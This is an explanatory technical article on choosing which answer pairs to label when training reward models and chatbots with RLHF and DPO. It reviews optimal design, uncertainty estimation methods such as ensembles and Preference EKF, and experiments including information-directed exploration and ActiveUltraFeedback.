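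In the flats example with error-free answers, comparing A with C always removes half of the probability, because type 1 people pick A and everyone else picks C. Comparing A with D is guaranteed to remove only 20%, because most people pick A, which rules out only type 3. Like the maximum-information rule, volume removal can rank a question highly even though its answer doesn't change the recommendation. Comparing the poor flats E and F is such a question, and it ranks above comparing A with D because it removes at least 45%.

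Worse, allowing for mistaken answers can lead the system to ask a useless question. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person who compares flat A with itself picks each copy half the time. If the system uses how unlikely an answer was to measure the volume it removed, this question gets the highest possible score. The subtraction in the maximum-information rule prevents this error.

### Designing questions to measure every attribute

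Statisticians have long studied how to get the most precise estimates from a limited number of measurements, a field called optimal design. To apply it to chatbots, researchers usually start with a language model that turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The reward model learns a weight for each number, and the score is the weighted sum. If z is the difference between two answers' embeddings, and p is the probability that people prefer the first answer, one comparison provides the following Fisher information, a measure of how precisely it helps to determine the weights:

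Fisher information = p(1 − p) × z zᵀ

The first factor is largest, at 0.25, when people are equally likely to choose either answer. It falls to about 0.10 when 88% of them would choose the same one. The second factor, a table of products of the entries in z, shows which attributes the comparison measures. For example, comparing two answers that differ only in length gives no information about the weight for politeness.

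A D-optimal design chooses the comparisons that maximize the determinant of the total information, which makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible. Suppose a developer can ask for ten comparisons, each between answers that differ by one unit in either length or politeness, and people are equally likely to choose either answer. Nine comparisons about length and one about politeness give a determinant of 2.25 × 0.25 = 0.56. Five of each are better, giving 1.25 × 1.25 = 1.56. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes two methods from that year that use D-optimal designs. A G-optimal design instead minimizes the largest uncertainty about any pair.

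### When the answer is already clear

Zhao and Jun argue that both designs waste labels because they consider only how uncertain a score difference is, not whether that uncertainty leaves the winner in doubt. Suppose the system is confident that the first answer in a pair scores between 1 and 5 points higher than the second. This interval is wide, but the first answer wins at every value in it. For another pair, the interval runs from −0.2 to 0.6. It is much narrower, but either answer could be better.

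Their simpler method asks about the pair with the most remaining uncertainty, which they define as the amount by which the interval would have to shrink to exclude zero:

remaining uncertainty = half the interval's width − size of the estimated difference

For the first pair, this is 2 − 3 = −1, so that comparison is already settled. For the second, it is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so the system asks about that pair.

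Zhao and Jun prove that no longer asking about a pair once its winner is clear can save many labels in a case they constructed. The aim is to identify the better answer in each of d pairs, which all measure different attributes. The two answers' scores differ by 1 in every pair except one, where they differ by a much smaller amount, ε. A G-optimal method spreads its questions almost evenly across the pairs, so it needs labels in proportion to d/ε². Zhao and Jun's method stops asking about the easy pairs early, so it needs labels in proportion to d + 1/ε². With 20 pairs and an ε of 0.1, these figures are 2,000 and 120, leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors. The advantage depends on a mixture of easy and hard pairs. If the scores differed by only ε in all 20 pairs, both methods would need labels in proportion to d/ε².

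They also designed a more elaborate method that plans its questions in rounds. The main term in its guarantee is within a constant factor of the minimum that any method would need. The factor is about 1.2 if no score difference exceeds 2, but about 19 if differences can be as large as 5, so the guarantee is much looser when some answers are far better than others.

One of Zhao and Jun's simulations shows that asking only about the closest pairs can backfire. It had 60 clear pairs and 40 close ones, described by 15 attributes. The close pairs all differed in the same way, apart from the difference that decided the winner. A rule that always chose the pair with the smallest estimated difference used most of its questions on the close pairs and learned little about the other attributes. It could confirm far fewer winners than any other method, including random selection. Their planned method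 did best, but the simulation used 10,000 to 20,000 labels, an average of at least 100 per pair. Human labelling projects rarely collect that many labels for one pair. Their simpler method also did better than five alternatives on real comparisons of chatbot answers.

A larger objection to Zhao and Jun's goal is that it counts every wrongly ranked pair as equally bad, even though choosing the worse of two nearly identical answers does almost no harm. In the three-answer example, the important error is the high score for answer 3, and a method that uses its labels to compare answers of nearly equal quality might not correct it. Zhao and Jun acknowledge that how a reward model's performance affects the final chatbot is an open question.

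### Keeping track of uncertainty in a neural network

These designs assume a simple weighted sum. For neural networks, the usual ensemble is expensive because it means training several of them. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, offer a cheaper method called Preference EKF. It is based on the extended Kalman filter, which engineers use to estimate things they can't observe directly from a series of noisy measurements. The filter stores a best estimate of the network's parameters and a measure of how uncertain each one is, and it updates both after every answer:

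new estimate = old estimate + gain × (actual answer − predicted probability)

If the model predicted a 70% chance that the person would pick the first clip and they do, the error is 0.3. If they pick the other clip, the error is −0.7, so the correction is larger and in the opposite direction. The gain is higher for parameters that the system is unsure about and that affect the prediction.

The uncertainty record can become too large because its size grows with the square of the number of parameters. The network in the main experiments had two hidden layers of 64 units, and the 4,096 connections between those layers alone would need a record with almost 17 million entries. Zhou and Biyik therefore let the parameters vary only along 200 directions, which they find from the path the network takes during a short initial training run. This reduces the record to 40,000 entries. The filter can quickly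 produce many plausible reward models, which the system uses to find the question with the highest expected information.

They tested the method on 12 simulated tasks, including walking robots, a robotic hand that twirls a pen, and mazes. Each system started with eight labelled comparisons and asked for 60 more from a pool of 150,000. A program supplied the answers and made mistakes in roughly 5% to 15% of them. The researchers compared Preference EKF with four other ways of estimating uncertainty:

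- an ensemble of five networks
- dropout, which randomly switches off parts of one network to get varied predictions
- a Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around the best parameters
- last-layer sampling, which draws many versions of the network's final layer

Preference EKF took about 12 minutes to run, the ensemble took roughly five times as long, and last-layer sampling took 13 hours. Preference EKF was faster partly because each update used only the newest answer, while the other methods also reused all the earlier ones. With actively chosen questions, Preference EKF predicted the answers to new comparisons significantly better than the ensemble, dropout and the Laplace approximation, and about as well as last-layer sampling.

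The table shows how much each method gained from choosing its questions, compared with its own random version. The gain is measured by how well the method predicted new answers over the whole run. The p-value is the chance of a gain at least this large if choosing questions made no difference.

| Method | Gain from choosing questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
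| Last-layer sampling | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| Preference EKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Preference EKF gained almost nothing from choosing its questions, and the difference was not statistically significant. The ensemble gained the most, but it scored 0.05 below Preference EKF when both chose their questions. Preference EKF with random questions therefore scored about 0.04 higher than the ensemble with chosen ones. On these tasks, how a method learned from each answer mattered more than how it chose its questions.

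The selection rule also mattered. When the researchers used disagreement instead of expected information, neither Preference EKF nor last-layer sampling did better than its random version. This agrees with what Christiano and colleagues found on some of their tasks nine years earlier.

Zhou and Biyik also trained simulated robots with the learned reward models. The robots performed about equally well with all five methods, and about as well as or slightly worse than robots trained on the true rewards. Better predictions of people's choices therefore didn't clearly improve the robots' behaviour. Their method is designed for one person's preferences, and when they used answers from a crowd of real people, none of the five methods predicted them well. They say it is unclear whether the approach would work for reward models the size of a large language model.

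### Which uncertainty estimates to trust

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four methods of estimating uncertainty in reward models of that kind, with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. The first trains an ensemble of small networks on top of a fixed language model, and the second trains an ensemble of lightweight adjustments to the language model itself. The third applies dropout to a model trained with DPO, and the fourth learns a single weighted sum with a Laplace approximation.

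Each method gives every answer a score and a range around it. The researchers call a prediction confident if the two answers' ranges don't overlap. Their ranking of the methods rewards confident predictions that are right and penalizes those that are wrong, since a system that is confidently wrong about a pair has no reason to ask about it. They trained the models on three sets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested them on a separate benchmark.

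The weighted sum did best in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it on one of the three training sets. The size of the language model and its earlier training mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that kept the language model fixed did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model, on about 26 million comparisons. Most earlier studies started from general-purpose models, so their results may understate what these methods can do. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

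The paper also describes a problem with measuring an ensemble's disagreement by the spread of its raw scores. Two models can agree about every pair even if one scores every answer 5 points higher, so the spread can indicate great uncertainty where there is none. The researchers prevent this by training each model to keep its scores centred on zero. Christiano and colleagues' rule for choosing questions avoids the problem because it compares the models' predictions about pairs.

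*RewardUQ* measures only the quality of the estimates, because the results of later training depend on many other things. It therefore doesn't show that the top-ranked method would choose the most useful questions or produce the best chatbot.

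## Experiments that use reward uncertainty to choose what people compare

Measuring uncertainty helps with labelling only if it leads to better questions. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether it does on language models in 2024 and 2026, and a group at the Politecnico di Milano ran a smaller test in 2025. In all three studies, using uncertainty to choose which pairs to compare worked better than choosing them at random. However, another AI model answered the questions in place of people.

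### Uncertain or evenly split

Suppose a reward model predicts a 50% chance that a labeller will prefer one chatbot answer to another. Labellers may be evenly split, in which case more labels won't change the prediction. Or nearly all of them may prefer the same answer, and the model hasn't yet learned which. A label is much more useful in the second case, but the prediction is 50% in both.

Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) show in *Epistemic Neural Networks* that a system can tell these cases apart by predicting several labels together. If both models in an ensemble of two predict a 50% chance that a labeller picks the first answer, the prediction for the next labeller is still 50% after one labeller picks it. If one model predicts 90% and the other 10%, their average is also 50%. But once a labeller picks the first answer, Bayes' rule gives the 90% model nine times as much weight as the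 other, and the prediction for the next labeller rises to 82%.

An epistemic neural network is a network that can make joint predictions of this kind. It takes an extra input, called an epistemic index, and its output for the same answer can change with the index. The more the output changes, the more the network still has to learn about that answer. A simple example is an ensemble, where the index is a randomly drawn number that determines which member makes the prediction (*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks*, 2023).

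Osband and colleagues prove that a network can predict single labels very well and still lead to decisions no better than random guesses. They also prove that good joint predictions, which cover several labels together, always lead to nearly optimal decisions. Large ensembles make good joint predictions but take a lot of computation, so the researchers designed a small add-on network called an epinet. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a network with an epinet made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer parameters than two of those networks combined.

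The Google DeepMind studies of chatbots used ensembles but reduced the computation needed by attaching many small networks to one shared language model. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a system for building preference datasets, uses the same design.

### A hundred answers from a fixed language model

In the 2024 study, Dwaracherla and colleagues had Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, write 100 candidate answers to each prompt. A selection rule picked two of them to compare. After every 32 comparisons, the researchers updated the reward model but left Gemini Nano unchanged. The reward model was an ensemble of ten small networks that shared Gemini Nano's internal representation of the text.

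To measure progress, they took 2,048 new prompts, generated 100 answers to each and kept the one with the highest score. The win rate was the average probability that the simulated labeller would prefer this answer to an ordinary one from Gemini Nano.

They compared four selection rules. Passive sampling took two answers as they came from the language model. The maximum-information rule chose the pair for which the ensemble's predictions varied most, and double Thompson sampling chose two answers that each had some chance of being the best. The fourth rule, Boltzmann exploration, used a single reward model with no measure of uncertainty. It drew answers at random but favoured those with high scores:

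chance of drawing an answer ∝ e^(score / temperature)

If three answers score 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives them a 67%, 24% and 9% chance of being drawn first. At 0.1, the rule almost always draws the top answer first, and at a temperature of 10, the chances are nearly equal. Low temperatures worked best in the experiment.

Double Thompson sampling did best overall. With about 3,000 comparisons, it reached the win rate that passive sampling reached with 30,000, and the saving seemed to grow as the target win rate rose. It also did much better than Boltzmann exploration, the best rule that didn't use uncertainty estimates.

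The maximum-information rule did very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. The researchers suggest that it kept choosing comparisons that didn't help find the best answer, as in the comparison of the poor flats E and F. Poor tuning is a less likely explanation, because they adjusted the training settings separately for each rule.

The tenfold saving may depend on how the reward model was trained. At any time, it trained on only the latest 3,200 comparisons. Passive sampling needed 30,000 comparisons, but might have needed fewer if the model could have kept training on the older ones. This limit may also help explain why every method's win rate eventually levelled off, although the researchers attribute that to the reward model's small size.

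A separate check supports the view that uncertainty estimates were responsible for the improvement. After 40,000 comparisons, the ensemble and the single reward model were about equally good at predicting individual choices, but the ensemble was much better at joint predictions. Double Thompson sampling improved as the researchers added members to the ensemble, but improved little beyond about ten.

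### How a wrong ranking lasts

Dwaracherla and colleagues examined one prompt to see how uncertainty helped. Double Thompson sampling and Boltzmann exploration ended up with different answers to it. The simulated labeller preferred the answer from double Thompson sampling 57.5% of the time, so the difference in quality was small.

During training, the ensemble sometimes predicted that the worse answer would win, but the range within two standard deviations of its average prediction always included the possibility that the better one would. After 40,000 comparisons, the ensemble's average prediction favoured the better answer, while the single reward model used for Boltzmann exploration still predicted that the worse one would win.

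The prompt came from the test set, so neither system asked people to compare these two answers. Comparisons on other prompts must have corrected the ensemble's ranking. Double Thompson sampling presumably chose some useful ones because the ensemble's reward estimates for answers of this kind were still uncertain. Boltzmann exploration did not track this uncertainty, so it could not target comparisons that might correct its ranking.

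This one prompt illustrates the mechanism but does not show how often the mechanism matters, since the researchers picked the prompt as an example.

### A challenger beside the best answer

The same study tested a version of the challenger idea. One answer was always the highest-scoring one, and the other, the challenger, was drawn by Boltzmann sampling with its own temperature. At a low temperature, the challenger was usually the second-best answer, while at a high temperature it could be any of the other 99. Even at the best temperature, this did no better than ordinary Boltzmann exploration. The researchers also found no benefit more generally from using different temperatures for the two answers.

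Showing a more varied answer beside the best one was therefore not enough. A single reward model can give a challenger a low score, but it can't show whether that score is reliable. Likewise, a system that uses only expected values would choose flat B as the challenger instead of C, though B is nobody's favourite.

*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses uncertainty to choose both answers. The system draws a plausible reward model at random and shows the answer that model rates highest. If the comparison is for an ordinary user, the system draws another reward model and shows the answer that one rates highest too, so both answers should be good. If the comparison is for a paid labeller, the second answer is the one whose result against the first is most uncertain.

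They argue that Dwaracherla and colleagues confused these two situations. Double Thompson sampling is designed to keep both answers good during learning, but the 2024 study measured only how well the system chose answers afterwards, so another rule might have done better in that test. In experiments with language models of 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters, their own system learned from fewer comparisons than two earlier methods that also selected which comparisons to ask for.

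### Adjusting the balance

Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, let the designer set how much the challenger should explore. Their system estimates uncertainty with a Laplace approximation, applied only to the last layer of the reward model, which has about 512 parameters. It draws a plausible set of scores and takes the answer with the highest one. It then picks a rival with this formula:

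rival's score = α × how strong the rival looks + (1 − α) × how uncertain the outcome is

The system measures both quantities in standard deviations from the average candidate, so they are on the same scale. Suppose rival X is 1.5 above average for strength and 0.5 below for uncertainty, and rival Y is 0.5 below for strength and 2 above for uncertainty. Y scores higher when α is 0.5 (0.75 to 0.5), and X scores higher when α is 0.8 (1.1 to 0).

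The weight α plays the same role as in McGinty and Smyth's adaptive selection, which balanced a good match against something different. Here, α balances a strong rival against an uncertain one, which need not look different. Even when α is 1, the system explores a little because it draws the first answer's score from a range of plausible values.

The researchers first tried the method on the Rosenbrock function, a standard test function whose lowest point lies in a narrow, curved valley. The system could only ask which of two points was better. Over 38 runs with two variables, it found the lowest point with the fewest questions when α was 0.5.

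They then trained a reward model for chatbot answers, starting from Pythia-70M, a language model with only 70 million parameters. The model wrote new answers throughout training, and PairRM, an existing reward model, replaced the labellers. The table gives the share of new comparisons that each reward model predicted correctly.

| How the system chose pairs | 1,400 comparisons, average of three runs | 3,500 comparisons, one run |
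|---|---|---|
| α = 0 (most uncertain rival) | 59.6% | 58.7% |
| α = 0.2 | 58.5% | 58.9% |
| α = 0.5 | 59.7% | 61.6% |
| α = 0.8 | 57.7% | 61.5% |
| α = 1 (strong rival) | 59.3% | 63.5% |
| Random pairs | 56.1% | 54.9% |

Every value of α did better than choosing pairs at random in both tests, which is the strongest result here. The choice of α made little difference with 1,400 comparisons. The results for 0, 0.5 and 1 were within half a percentage point of each other, less than the variation of about 1.4 points between runs at 0.5.

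With 3,500 comparisons, an α of 1 did best. Cercola and colleagues suggest that the reward model was less uncertain by then, so exploration was less useful. This would fit Pu and Chen's advice to offer variety early in a search and closer matches later. But the evidence comes from a single run with 1,000 test questions, and the sampling error on each result is about 3 points in either direction. The accuracy for random pairs also fell slightly when the system had two and a half times as much data, which suggests that other differences between the tests, or chance, affected the results.

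All of the reward models were weak, since guessing would be right 50% of the time. The researchers measured only how well the models predicted choices, not whether they produced better chatbots. They plan to develop a version that adjusts α during training.

### Updating the language model after every batch

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) measured the chatbot itself. Several of them had worked on the 2024 study, in which the language model stayed fixed. This time they trained a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, on up to 200,000 prompts about subjects such as coding, science and writing, and compared four methods.

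| Method | When the language model changes | Which answers the system compares |
|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | After all the comparisons | Two random answers from the original model |
| Periodic RLHF | After every 25,600 comparisons | Two random answers from the latest version |
| Online RLHF | After every 64 comparisons | Two of 16 answers from the current model, chosen at random |
| Information-directed exploration | After every 64 comparisons | The two of those 16 whose outcome is most uncertain |

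Periodic RLHF retrains the original models on all the comparisons so far, which was too slow to do often. The two online methods instead make small adjustments to the current models.

In earlier versions of online RLHF, the chatbot improved for a while and then became much worse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with a small change to the training signal, which they call an affirmative nudge:

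signal = predicted chance that the answer wins − 0.5 + nudge

A positive signal makes an answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. If an answer has a 70% chance of beating another, the two signals without a nudge are 0.2 and −0.2. With a hypothetical nudge of 0.05, they become 0.25 and −0.15, so the training raises the better answer more strongly than it lowers the worse one. Two alternatives, going back to an earlier version of the chatbot and making smaller adjustments, gave worse results.

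For information-directed exploration, the researchers added an ensemble of 100 members to the reward model. Each member combines two small networks. One has fixed random parameters, so the members start with different predictions. The other learns from the comparisons and gradually corrects these predictions where there is evidence. The ensemble increases the number of parameters by less than 5%.

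Sixteen answers make 120 possible pairs, and the system asks about the pair on which the ensemble's predictions vary most. Christiano and colleagues used almost the same rule with an ensemble of three.

One prompt asked whether a comment about the water in fruit and vegetables was positive or negative. The pair of answers with the least variation was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the most variation was "positive" and "Neutral.", so a labeller's choice between them would show which judgement is right. Random selection can easily waste a question on two answers that differ only in wording.

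### How much came from exploration

With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, information-directed exploration reached the same win rate as offline RLHF with 200,000. Some of this tenfold reduction came from updating the language model continually, and would have occurred even with random pairs. Comparing offline with online RLHF shows the combined effect of continual updating, the nudge and a few other training changes, while the further gain from online RLHF to information-directed exploration shows the effect of choosing the pairs.

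That last comparison is reasonably fair. The two methods update their models equally often. Information-directed exploration uses a more complex network to calculate scores, but the researchers found that this network did not improve the other methods.

Both steps brought a clear improvement. The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review of the paper, says that online and periodic RLHF "help but do not close the gap". Asghari and colleagues describe the gains from online learning and from exploration as enormous, but the only figure they give, a tenfold saving, is for the two combined, so it doesn't show how much better questions help on their own.

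Periodic RLHF was also at a disadvantage in this range because it first updated the language model after 25,600 comparisons. Until then, it was the same as offline RLHF. Information-directed exploration had made more than 300 updates by 20,000 comparisons.

The researchers illustrate the improvement with a school maths problem, which asks how far a person walked if they would have gone 20 km further by walking at 14 km/h instead of 10 km/h. The chatbot trained with information-directed exploration calculated that the walk took five hours and gave the right answer, 50 km. The one trained with offline RLHF set up the correct equations but made an algebra mistake and answered that none of the listed options was right. The researchers chose this example because it was simple and extreme, so it doesn't show how often one chatbot was right when the other was wrong.

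The paper also predicts a thousandfold saving, with a million comparisons doing the work of a billion. This is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the following curve to the results of each method, where n is the number of comparisons and a and b are numbers chosen to match the data:

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n / a)^(−b)

The tenfold saving was measured, but the thousandfold saving is a prediction that depends on the curves keeping their shape beyond the data. The offline results only go up to 200,000 comparisons, so predicting the saving at a billion extends the curve by a factor of 5,000. Together, the two figures imply that each tenfold increase in comparisons would multiply the saving by about 15. The formula also assumes that both methods keep improving towards a win rate of 100%, but every method in the 2024 study levelled off.

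### Why maximum information did better in 2026

The maximum-information rule did worse than double Thompson sampling in the 2024 study, but a nearly identical rule was part of the most successful method in the 2026 study. These results are consistent because the 2026 study did not include double Thompson sampling. The 2026 study shows that choosing the most uncertain pair is better than choosing at random, but double Thompson sampling might have done better still.

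The rule's weakness may have done less harm in the 2026 study because the language model kept improving, though neither study tested this explanation. In the 2024 study, the candidates always came from the same model, so poor answers remained available and the rule could use questions on them. In the 2026 study, training made poor answers less common. The 16 candidates were increasingly answers that the chatbot might give, so learning about any of them was more likely to be useful.

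The flats example shows how this could work. With C unavailable, the maximum-information rule selects the comparison of E and F, which looks informative but is useless. If the agent has also taken E and F off the list, the same rule selects from A, B and D. The most informative comparisons are then A with D and B with D, and either would improve the recommendation by 1.6 points.

The studies differed in other ways that could also explain the results:

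- In 2024 the rule searched 4,950 pairs for each prompt, compared with 120 in 2026. A larger search is more likely to turn up a strange answer on which the ensemble's members disagree.
- The ensemble had ten members in 2024 and 100 in 2026, so the later estimates of disagreement should have been less erratic. The 2024 test that found little benefit beyond ten members covered only double Thompson sampling.
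- The 2024 test kept the highest-scoring of 100 answers, so it depended heavily on the reward model being right about the very best ones. In 2026 the researchers tested the answer that the trained chatbot gave.
- In 2026 the reward model's underlying language model also learned from the comparisons. In 2024 only the small networks on top of it did.

Liu, Chen and colleagues also update their language model continually, but they report that always asking about the most uncertain pair is not the best rule, even for paid labelling. For labellers, they prefer to keep one good answer in every pair and use uncertainty only to choose the other. Their results are some evidence that an improving language model is not enough to make maximum information the best rule.

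### What simulated labellers leave out

Both Google DeepMind studies simulated human choices using a reward model trained on real human comparisons. The reward model scored the two answers, the Bradley-Terry model turned the scores into a probability that one would be preferred, and the program chose between them at random with that probability. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces this kind of set-up to Gao, Schulman and Hilton's work on overoptimization, which used it to avoid the expense of human feedback.

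Researchers deliberately made the simulator much larger than the model that learns from it, because they consider people's preferences more complex than anything the learner can represent and want the simulated preferences to be too. The 2024 simulator was built on Gemini Pro, while the learner used Gemini Nano, and the 2026 simulator was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Simulation lets researchers give every method the same judge and run comparisons that would be expensive with people.

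Dwaracherla and colleagues found that their simulator agreed with the human preference in 75.5% of held-out comparisons about helpfulness. Some of the disagreement is unavoidable, because people disagree with each other. When a question was repeated, the simulator gave the same answer only about 62% of the time on average. Two people chosen at random would agree about that often on a pair where three-quarters of people prefer the same response. The researchers say the simulator behaves more like a pool of different labellers than like one person, who would usually give the same answer twice.

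The greatest weakness is that the same simulator answered the questions and judged the results. If the simulator slightly overrates answers with a confident tone, a method that learns quickly from its choices will also learn this mistake quickly, and will score higher for it. The experiments therefore measure how fast each method learned the simulator's preferences, not how well those preferences match real people's.

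The experiments also favour the learners by simulating people's choices with the Bradley-Terry model, which is the model the learners assume. Real labellers may make mistakes for reasons other than close scores, such as long, technical or unfamiliar answers. These mistakes could affect active methods more than random ones, because the pairs on which an ensemble disagrees may be the ones that people find hard to judge.

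Cercola and colleagues used PairRM, which does not avoid either problem because it is also a reward model. They list the lack of human raters as a limitation of their study.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) offers some reassurance about simulated raters, though from a small experiment in another area. Eight people rated recorded behaviour in simulated tasks, and the researchers trained reward models on each person's ratings. The participants used between 4 and 12 rating levels, and often gave different ratings to behaviour that the simulated rater would have treated as about equal. Even so, the systems trained on human ratings did only slightly worse than those trained on simulated ones. But the tasks had a known goal, which makes ratings much easier to simulate than people's opinions of a chatbot's answers.

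## When choosing the pair beats picking at random

Two studies from 2026 disagree sharply about whether developers should choose pairs carefully when training a chatbot with DPO. *ActiveUltraFeedback* reports that a good selection rule can match or beat other methods with a sixth of the labels. *Random Is Hard to Beat*, by Oh, Lee and colleagues, found no consistent benefit from careful selection, which took about 20 times as long. Differences in the selection rules and the sources of answers probably explain much of the disagreement.

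### Nine ways to pick a pair

ActiveUltraFeedback, a study from ETH Zurich, used 30 open-weight language models from 12 families to answer about 60,000 prompts. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, so their answers varied widely in quality. A selection rule picked two answers to each prompt, and the language model Qwen 3 235B judged which was better. An ensemble of 20 small networks predicted a score for each answer and a range around it, and the system updated the ensemble after every 64 prompts.

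Four of the nine rules ignore these predictions:

- Random selection takes any two of the 30 answers.
- The UltraFeedback rule has the judge score four random answers, then pairs the best with one of the other three.
- MaxMin has the judge score all 30 answers, then pairs the best with the worst.
- DeltaQwen always pairs an answer from Qwen 3 32B with one from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. It assumes that the larger model's answer is better, so it needs no judge.

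Three rules come from research on dueling bandits: double Thompson sampling, a maximum-information rule called InfoMax, and MaxMinLCB, which picks the answer with the best worst-case result against any rival and pairs it with the rival that gives that worst case.

The last two rules are new, and both aim for a large difference in quality. Double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws two plausible sets of scores, then pairs the highest-scoring answer in one with the lowest-scoring answer in the other. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest quality difference that the predicted ranges allow.

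Suppose the system thinks answer K is worth between 6 and 8, L between 3 and 9, and M between 2 and 4. All three dueling bandit rules compare K with L, since either could be the best. DeltaUCB compares L with M, because L could be worth 9 and M only 2. If every value within a range is equally likely, DRTS compares K with M 64% of the time, L with M 33%, and K with L 3%.

### Results for chatbots and reward models

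The researchers used each rule's pairs to train a chatbot with 8 billion parameters and, separately, a reward model. They tested the chatbot on maths, following instructions, truthfulness and AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares its answers with another model's. Before training, the chatbot averaged 50.6 out of 100. The reward model started at 29.0 on RewardBench 2, a test of how well it recognises the best answer. The table also shows the average difference between the judge's scores for the two answers in a pair, on a scale of 1 to 5.

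| Selection rule | Difference in quality | Chatbot's gain (points) | Reward model's gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMinLCB | 0.2 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.3 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| InfoMax | 0.5 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.9 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| Random | 1.0 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| DeltaQwen | 1.6 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| DeltaUCB | 2.6 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| DRTS | 2.8 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| MaxMin | 3.3 | 11.1 | 31.8 |

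The four rules that produced large differences improved the chatbot by 11 to 14 points, while the others improved it by less than 5. All three dueling bandit rules did worse than random selection. Double Thompson sampling found good answers, but both answers in its pairs averaged more than 4.5 out of 5, which left little difference to learn from. InfoMax often chose answers from small, older models because their quality was hard to predict.

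For reward models, by contrast, InfoMax and random selection did reasonably well, and DeltaQwen did worst by far. The researchers attribute DeltaQwen's poor result to a lack of variety, because it always compares the same two models. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) describes the risk of using a fixed pair of models. If one of them usually writes longer answers or formats them differently, training may reward length or formatting instead of quality.

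The claim about one-sixth of the labels comes from the chatbot results. Chatbots trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB did better than those trained on 60,000 pairs from random selection, the UltraFeedback rule or the dueling bandit rules. Reward models improved more slowly and needed about 40,000 pairs to match the full dataset. The claim also leaves out DeltaQwen, which produced the best chatbot in the main test without any labels from the judge.

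### How firm the advantage is

AlpacaEval 2 accounts for much of the improvement. DRTS gained 25.9 points on that test, while random selection gained 7.7. Without it, DRTS's lead over random selection falls from 8.1 points to 4.7, which is still substantial.

The researchers also tuned the active rules on the same benchmarks they used to report the results, choosing from up to 12 combinations of settings. Random selection had no settings to tune. When they repeated the two new methods five times, the average gains were lower than in the main results. The chatbot gained 11.4 points with DRTS and 10.1 with DeltaUCB, still far more than with random selection. The reward model gained 27.7 and 28.2, about the same as the 27.8 from the single run with random selection. On three other collections of prompts, DeltaUCB beat random selection by 2.3 to 3.9 points for reward models, so it may have a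 small advantage there, but the advantage for chatbots is much clearer.

Even that advantage depends on the training method. SimPO, a variant of DPO that corrects for the length of answers, gave the following results.

| Selection rule | Gain with DPO (points) | Gain with SimPO (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 16.6 |
| DeltaQwen | 13.7 | 14.5 |
| DeltaUCB | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| DRTS | 12.7 | 18.1 |

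The gap between random selection and DRTS shrank to 1.5 points, about the normal variation between SimPO runs. Random pairs with SimPO also did better than any selection rule with DPO. A developer with plenty of labels could therefore gain more by changing the training method than by choosing pairs. Selection still helped when labels were few, because random selection with SimPO scored high only on large datasets.

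### Learning from the difference between two answers

DRTS and DeltaUCB are based on an idea from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that a chatbot can learn from the difference between two answers even if both are worse than its own.

They tested this with a model that wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. When they trained it to imitate answers with three headings, the average fell to 4.4. When they used DPO to train it to prefer three headings to two, the average rose to 81.1. The model turned almost every word into a heading, even though every example had fewer headings than it usually wrote. Reversing the preference reduced the average to 1.1, and training on pairs in which both answers had three headings left it almost unchanged, at 6.1.

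Geng and colleagues used the same approach to improve a chatbot with 8 billion parameters. They paired answers from a 3-billion-parameter model with worse ones from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Training on these pairs raised the chatbot's average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Training it instead on a dataset with answers from much stronger models, which cost about $10,000 to label with GPT-4o, raised the score to 63.0.

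*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) explains the mathematics in a simplified model of DPO. Each answer is a list of features, and one training step changes the chatbot's weights for those features by

change ∝ 1 / (1 + e^m) × (features of the preferred answer − features of the rejected answer)

The margin m measures how much training has already favoured the preferred answer over the rejected one.

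Suppose the preferred answer scores 3 for accuracy and 5 for wordiness, and the rejected one scores 1 and 5. The answers differ only in accuracy, so training makes the chatbot more accurate without making it wordier, even though both answers are too long. Now suppose both answers are accurate, with scores of 5 and 4.9, but the preferred one scores 5 for wordiness and the other 3. They differ mostly in wordiness, so training mainly makes the chatbot wordier. This is one way a clear contrast in accuracy can train a chatbot better than two good answers.

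### Limits of a large difference

*Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) argues that pairs with a large difference in quality are less useful for training because the chatbot can easily tell the two apart. The formula supports this only once the chatbot has learned the difference. At the start, m is 0 for every pair, so even an easy pair has a weight of 0.5 and can teach the chatbot a lot. If m reaches 3, the weight falls to about 0.05 and the pair teaches it very little.

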